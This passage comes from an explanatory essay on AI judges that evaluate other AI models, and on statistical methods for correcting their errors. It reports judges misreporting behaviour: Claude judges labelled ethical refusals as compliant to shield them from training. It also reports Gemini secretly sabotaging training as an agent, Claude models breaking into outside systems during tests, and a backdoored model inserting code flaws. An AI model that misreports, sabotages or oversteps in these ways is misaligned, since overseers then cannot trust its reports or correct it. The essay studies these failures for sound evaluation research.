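In the standard version, five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of judgments. Reversing the consequence cut the error rate from 85.6% to 16.7% for Claude Mythos Preview and from 74.4% to 3.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. A judge that had only misread the transcripts would have made about as many mistakes in both versions. In some of their written reasoning, the judges also acknowledged the refusal and then gave the consequence as the reason for the false label. One Sonnet 4.6 judge called the arrangement "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself".

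In the earlier example with 1,000 models, if the judge missed 85.6% of the misaligned ones, a model that passed would have a 9.1% chance of being misaligned. The comparison is hypothetical because many people would consider these refusals right. The fault was the judge's false report. A judge that will misreport good conduct to protect it might also misreport bad conduct that it wrongly believes is good.

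Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled 82.2% of its own model's refusals, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 mislabelled about as many of them. So it doesn't seem to have mattered much whether the judge and the target were exactly the same model. The experiment included no refusals by other companies' models, so it can't show whether Claude judges would protect those too.

Judges from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking companies on this basis, because they chose conduct that Claude models tend to care about and did not search equally for issues that might influence the others. Gemini's conduct as an agent was again a poor guide to its verdicts as a judge. In another of their experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as a research agent and secretly sabotaged training that it considered harmful to an AI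 model's welfare in 11 of 20 runs, but as a judge it hardly ever gave a false label to protect refusals on similar grounds.

Lynch and colleagues tried two remedies with the standard consequence. In one, they used a stricter rubric that explicitly counted an ethical refusal as non-compliance. In the other, they kept the original rubric but let the judge decline to choose a label.

| Judge | Wrong label, original rubric | No usable label, stricter rubric | Wrong label, original rubric with option to decline |
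|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 75.6% | 4.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 1.1% | 16.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 37.8% | 26.7% |

The stricter rubric cut wrong labels to between 6.7% and 23.3% for all five Claude judges. Opus 4.8 then gave the correct label 92.2% of the time, while Mythos Preview mostly refused. When they were given the option to decline, the Claude judges usually did, but none gave the correct label. An open refusal is much less harmful than a false label, because the developer can see it and send the transcript to someone else. The remaining false labels are harder to excuse, since the judge could have declined, and they fell to 3.3% or less when the consequence was reversed.

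The same thing happened when the judge had also conducted the audit. Lynch and colleagues asked the investigator in Petri, the auditing tool, to label the target at the end of the session. With the standard consequence, Opus 4.6 mislabelled the target in all 10 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, and GPT-5.4 in none. With the reversed consequence, none of the 30 runs produced a wrong label. One Opus 4.6 report accurately described the target's refusal and then labelled it compliant, so a program that collected only the labels would have missed an error that a person reading the report would have found.

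A developer can, and probably should, avoid stating the consequence. But without the sentence about consequences, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label in 27.8% of judgments. In the cases the researchers inspected, the judges no longer mentioned training and instead argued that a principled refusal was a kind of compliance. This looks more like a difference in values, which the stricter rubric addresses.

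### Planting a known fault

Researchers can properly measure how well a judge detects a fault when they plant the fault themselves. In the Bloom test, Claude judges detected most of the odd traits planted in other Claude models, but the judges did not share those traits.

Audits of planted faults also need clean models for comparison. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) trained a model to insert security flaws into code when it inferred that it was working alongside other AI agents. An auditor that didn't know this examined 36 unlabelled samples of the model's output and had to decide whether the model had a hidden policy. It answered yes in 10 of 10 runs, but also in 9 of 10 runs on a clean model, so the answer barely distinguished the two models. The trigger it named distinguished them far better. The auditor identified the presence of other agents as the trigger in 9 of 10 runs on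 the altered model and in none on the clean one.

False alarms were common in another experiment. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for planted quirks without a list of candidates. When Sonnet was shown answers from a Llama model with no planted quirk, it correctly said there was none in only 49% of trials with one prompt and 53% with another. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours, counts an audit as successful only if the auditor identifies the core of the behaviour, which prevents credit for vague suspicions. But at least one of its auditor prompts states that a quirk is present. A developer checking a new model before release doesn't have that information, so success with such a prompt can overstate how well the auditor would do in that setting.

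These experiments alter the target. Researchers have also planted traits in judges, although *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did so to find out whether the traits reach a student through the judge's scores, not whether the judge can detect them. To isolate the effect of sharing, an experiment would plant the same fault in some judges and some targets, and compare miss rates on the faulty targets:

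cost of sharing = miss rate of judges with the fault − miss rate of judges without it

Training a fault into a judge could also make it a worse judge in general, so the researchers would have to repeat the comparison with a second fault that neither group of judges has. Suppose the altered judges missed the shared fault in 40% of cases and the unaltered ones in 10%. If the altered judges also missed the second fault 15 percentage points more often, only half of the 30-point difference would be due to sharing the fault. The researchers would also need to include targets without faults, because a judge could avoid missing any fault by flagging every target.

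A rougher test is whether a judge can find known faults from real use. After Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again, and no others as serious. This is good evidence that Claude can recognise serious misconduct by Claude models when it looks for a specific kind. But four cases are too few to estimate the miss rate well. A search that caught each incident only half the time would have a one in 16 chance of finding all four.

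### The case for a related judge

Some researchers expect a related model to be the better judge because it has inside knowledge of the target. Garg cites a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that models also explained their own internal workings better than other models did, including more capable ones. If this advantage extends to related models, a related judge might predict which situations would lead the target to misbehave, or recognise as false an excuse that it would also give.

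It is doubtful that a model's insight into itself extends to other models in its family. The experiments compared a model with itself, whereas two models in a family have different weights. In Garg's study, coming from the same family didn't help a judge recognise the character of a story's author. Insight into the target also wouldn't stop a judge from misreporting if it had a motive to, and Garg points out that the monitor with the best access may share the target's values and blind spots.

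A stronger reason to use a relative is that it may be more capable, which is why Anthropic let Mythos Preview help audit itself. Greater ability can outweigh a shared fault. Suppose an unrelated judge misses 30% of faulty models, whatever the fault, while a more capable relative misses 5% of those with faults it doesn't share and 90% of those with faults it does. The relative misses fewer in total as long as less than about 29% of the faulty models have a fault it shares.

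If 10 of 100 faulty models have a shared fault, the relative passes about 14 of the 100 and the unrelated judge passes 30, so the relative is the better choice for a single check. But 9 of those 14 have the shared fault, compared with 3 of the 30, so most of the remaining faults are ones a relative can't detect. If the developer then has another judge check these 14 models, a second relative with the same blind spots would pass about 8 of them, while the unrelated judge would pass about 4.

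## How evidence from outside the loop corrects a judge

If the judge and the assistant both apply the false rule that no landlord may ever charge for faded paint, asking either of them again won't expose the mistake, but a housing lawyer or the text of the local law could. Evidence is independent when its errors don't come from the models being compared. The lawyer may be wrong too, but for other reasons, so the lawyer's mistakes won't regularly coincide with the models'.

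Labels can look independent when they aren't. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) measured AI judges against "ground truth" scores for 54 directories of code. Human experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. Most of the reported agreement is therefore agreement with another model, a weakness the paper acknowledges. A developer can guard against this by tracing each label to the person, program or event that produced it.

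### Three sources and what they cost

Mechanical checks are the cheapest source of outside evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that developers should never use a model judge to check certain properties, because replacing an exact observation with a generated label adds cost, delay and random variation but no information.

Programs can check for only a few alignment faults, but their results on other tests can still help interpret a judge's scores. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. AI judges scored the misbehaviour, while programs marked tests of science, arithmetic and instruction-following. The model with the largest rise in misaligned answers, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.7 points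 on the program-marked tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be a loss of ability.

A mechanical check also depends on its answer key. On one image-recognition test in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), the five most accurate models made 31% to 37% of their errors on images that judges considered mislabelled.

Human labels can cover a much wider range of judgements, but they are harder to collect. In *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), experts read 4,496 answers from four chatbots and decided whether each was consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Many of the violations made calm arguments about efficiency or risk without hateful language, so a filter for offensive words would miss them. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, notes that a new batch of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models without repeating the whole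 study also becomes harder as an organisation loses access to its original experts.

The third source is the record of what happened after people acted on a model's output, such as whether the tenant won the deposit back at a tribunal. Outcomes can reveal faults that testing missed, as Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview did. But they arrive late and can be hard to interpret, since a tenant may lose for reasons unrelated to the advice. Most disputes also never reach a tribunal.

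Rare faults also show up only after a lot of use. If n independent cases contain no fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. A clean record of 3,000 cases can't rule out a fault that occurs once in 1,000. And if a related model reads the logs and decides which events count as incidents, the record will also miss faults that model doesn't recognize.

### Correcting the flagged rate

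A developer who can't afford human labels for every answer can use a small labelled set to measure the judge's errors. Suppose the judge looks for faulty answers and flags 4% of them. *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty answers that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound answers that it leaves alone. The flagged rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

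Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At a specificity of 0.98, a sensitivity of 0.6 implies that about 3.4% of the answers are faulty. A sensitivity of 0.1 implies 25%. The table also shows what happens if the specificity is slightly different:

| Sensitivity | True rate if specificity is 0.975 | True rate if specificity is 0.98 | True rate if specificity is 0.985 |
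|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| 0.3 | 5.5% | 7.1% | 8.8% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 25% | 29% |

A judge that shares the target's fault belongs in the bottom row, because it misses most cases of that fault. The developer can't tell from the flagged rate alone which row applies, but could probably tell by having people label 100 randomly chosen answers. About 25 of those answers would be faulty in the worst case and about 3 in the best.

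A judge's agreement with experts is a poor substitute for its sensitivity, the share of faulty answers it catches. If 3.4% of answers are faulty, a judge that misses nine out of ten of those still agrees with the experts about 95% of the time, because most answers are sound and it passes them.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same correction to the pass mark:

adjusted limit = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × permitted failure rate

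If the developer permits 5% faulty answers, the adjusted limit on the flagged rate is 4.9% when the judge's sensitivity is 0.6 and 2.4% when it is 0.1. A flagged rate of 4% is acceptable in the first case and too high in the second. A real test would also allow for uncertainty in the estimates.

### Why calibration doesn't always carry over

To save money, a developer might measure the judge's errors on one model's answers and reuse the figures for the next model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. The test used biology questions with known answers, on which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as judge:

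| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, one calibration for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate calibration for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared calibration made the error worse and still gave an interval that excluded the true value. This happened because the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen than for Gemma. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a judge whose verdicts carry no information, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies every mistake in the calibration.

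A newer Gemma model used as the judge also ranked an older Gemma model below Qwen, so the direction of a judge's error can't be reliably predicted from whether the judge and the model it evaluates belong to the same family. The developer needs labels on the new model's own answers, especially if the judge is likely to miss some of that model's faults.

### How many labels a judge can save

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, corrects the judge without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of answers, and the judge scores both the sample and all the rest:

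estimate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the rest − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find faults in 11% of 400 answers, while the judge flags 5% of the same answers and 4% of the other 10,000. The judge is too lenient, but equally so in both groups, so the leniency cancels when one of its rates is subtracted from the other. The remaining one-point difference suggests that the 400 answers contain, by chance, slightly more faulty ones than usual. Setting λ to 1 subtracts that full point from the human figure and gives an estimate of 10%, while setting λ to 0 leaves the estimate at 11%.

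The best λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the labels, and it approaches zero for a useless judge. This makes the method more stable than the formula from disease screening. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a tuned version of PPI produced uncertainty intervals about a third as wide as the older formula's. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

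Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labelling such methods can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. However many answers the judge scores, it can make the human labels worth at most this many times their number:

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, ρ², is provably at most 0.5 when the judge is right about the target's answers no more often than the target is right about the questions. The judge can then reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half. This limit holds for any unbiased method that relies on random samples and yes-or-no verdicts.

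An accurate judge can still save few labels. Suppose a target model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The judge misses 50 of the wrong answers and flags 50 correct ones, so it is right 90% of the time, but half of its flags are false alarms. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels, ρ², is about 0.20, so using the judge saves only about 20% of the labels.

In tests on MMLU and on GPT-4's verdicts about chatbot answers, the gain stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. The limit is also higher when judging is easier than answering. For example, it rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges.

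Dorner and colleagues also showed that high agreement doesn't rule out a large bias. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can be wrong about a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction, so it could misrank two models whose true scores differ by almost 30 points. On yes-or-no questions, a judge that is strictly weaker than all the models it grades ranks them in reverse, because any additional question a better model gets right is one the judge gets wrong, and the judge marks the correct answer as a mistake.

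A developer faces this situation when it has just trained its best model and has only older models to judge it. Human labels, or some other source of truth, are still the main expense.

### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

With few human labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far off. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this problem by assuming only that the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate lie within certain bounds. Within those bounds, their method estimates both rates together with the failure rate, choosing the values that best explain the human labels and the judge's verdicts.

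The bounds come from the human labels. If people find 20 faulty answers and the judge catches 12 of them, the method estimates that the judge's sensitivity, the share of faulty answers it catches, is between roughly 47% and 71%. This range has a 75% chance of containing the true value. More labels narrow the range.

On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI and similar methods. Estimating the judge's errors separately for its more and less confident verdicts reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

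Wrong bounds can leave a bias that more data won't remove. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case in which the developer fixes each error rate at one value. If 5% of answers are faulty, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate adds 19 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the sensitivity. The labelled set must also contain the fault in question. If the judge misses a rare shared fault that never appears among the labels, the bounds will reflect how well it finds other faults.

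### Correction towards the judges' own consensus

Some methods avoid human labels by correcting each judge towards the average of all the judges. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten models answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs. The verdicts produced Elo ratings, which rise after a win and fall after a loss, as in chess. A small neural network learned how much each verdict should count, partly from how closely the two answers resembled the judge's own. It was trained to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average.

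On 100 new prompts with human preference labels, correction reduced the spread between judges by 63% and raised their average correlation with people from 0.65 to 0.81. However, a plain average of the uncorrected judges had a higher correlation, at 0.89.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the information about the judge's own answer and retrained the network. The judges agreed with one another slightly more than before, so a developer without human labels would have preferred this version. But their correlation with people fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction at all.

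Consensus helps when the judges' biases point in different directions. Suppose three judges misjudge an answer by +4, +1 and −2 points. Their average is only 1 point too high, so moving towards it improves the two worst judges. An error that all three share would remain, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may even reinforce a bias that most judges have. This risk is greatest when the judges are related models.

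### Agreement between judges and agreement with people

The emergent-misalignment benchmark shows how far the two kinds of agreement can differ. Domingues and colleagues used two judges from different companies, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, to score eight kinds of bad behaviour. They also had one person label 425 answers without seeing the judges' scores. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

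| Comparison | Average over eight behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with the human labels | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| GPT with the human labels | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| The two judges with each other | 0.80 | – |

On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both judges' agreement with the human labels was only 0.30. Yet they ranked all eight tested models in the same order, which would look like strong evidence of their accuracy to anyone without the human labels. Averaging their scores didn't improve agreement on one set of labelled answers, where the average reached a kappa of 0.73, against 0.74 for Llama alone.

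The two kinds of agreement aren't quite comparable, because the judges' agreement with each other covers almost five million answers, while the human-labelled set deliberately contains many difficult ones. But reweighting the labels to match the mix of ordinary answers didn't raise agreement with the human annotator. The figures for single behaviours rest on only about 22 answers each, and because there was only one annotator, some of the disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes.

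The low agreement on deception matters most because deception rose in all eight models and changed more than any other behaviour for nine of the thirteen training datasets. The benchmark's most consistent finding is therefore about a behaviour on which its judges often disagreed with the human annotator.

### Where human labels fall short

All these corrections move the judge towards what people would say, which may differ from the truth. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that PPI and a rival method both beat a small set of expert labels on average, but it treated the expert labels as correct. If experts overlook half of the faults, the corrected estimate will settle at about half the true rate. More labels from the same experts would narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to the true rate.

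Human raters can share a judge's taste, as they roughly shared GPT-4's in the study by Zheng and colleagues. If the raters and the judge both reward a confident, tidy answer, their verdicts match, so the human ratings don't correct the judge. Taste has less influence when raters are asked something more specific, such as whether the answer mentions that the law varies by place.

Expert labels also depend on how the experts interpret the criterion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that five experts can agree on an interpretation that another qualified group would reject. In *UDHRBench*, the same people wrote the questions and labelled the answers. They marked three chatbots as misaligned for agreeing that police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily based on crime statistics. Other specialists might disagree, and a judge calibrated to these labels would reflect the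 original group's view.

Raters also get tired. Someone who has read hundreds of long transcripts may start to skim and overlook that a warning is missing. Developers can check for this by mixing a few early transcripts back in later and comparing the verdicts, though this takes more of the raters' time.

The hardest limit to overcome is work that the raters can't assess. Dorner and colleagues note that their result also applies to people. If most crowdworkers are less accurate than the target, their labels are much less useful than correct ones. Hiring better-qualified experts costs more and only postpones the problem. For some technical work, a developer can instead require output that a program can check, such as a formal proof, but no equivalent check exists for whether a model should have told the tenant that the law varies.
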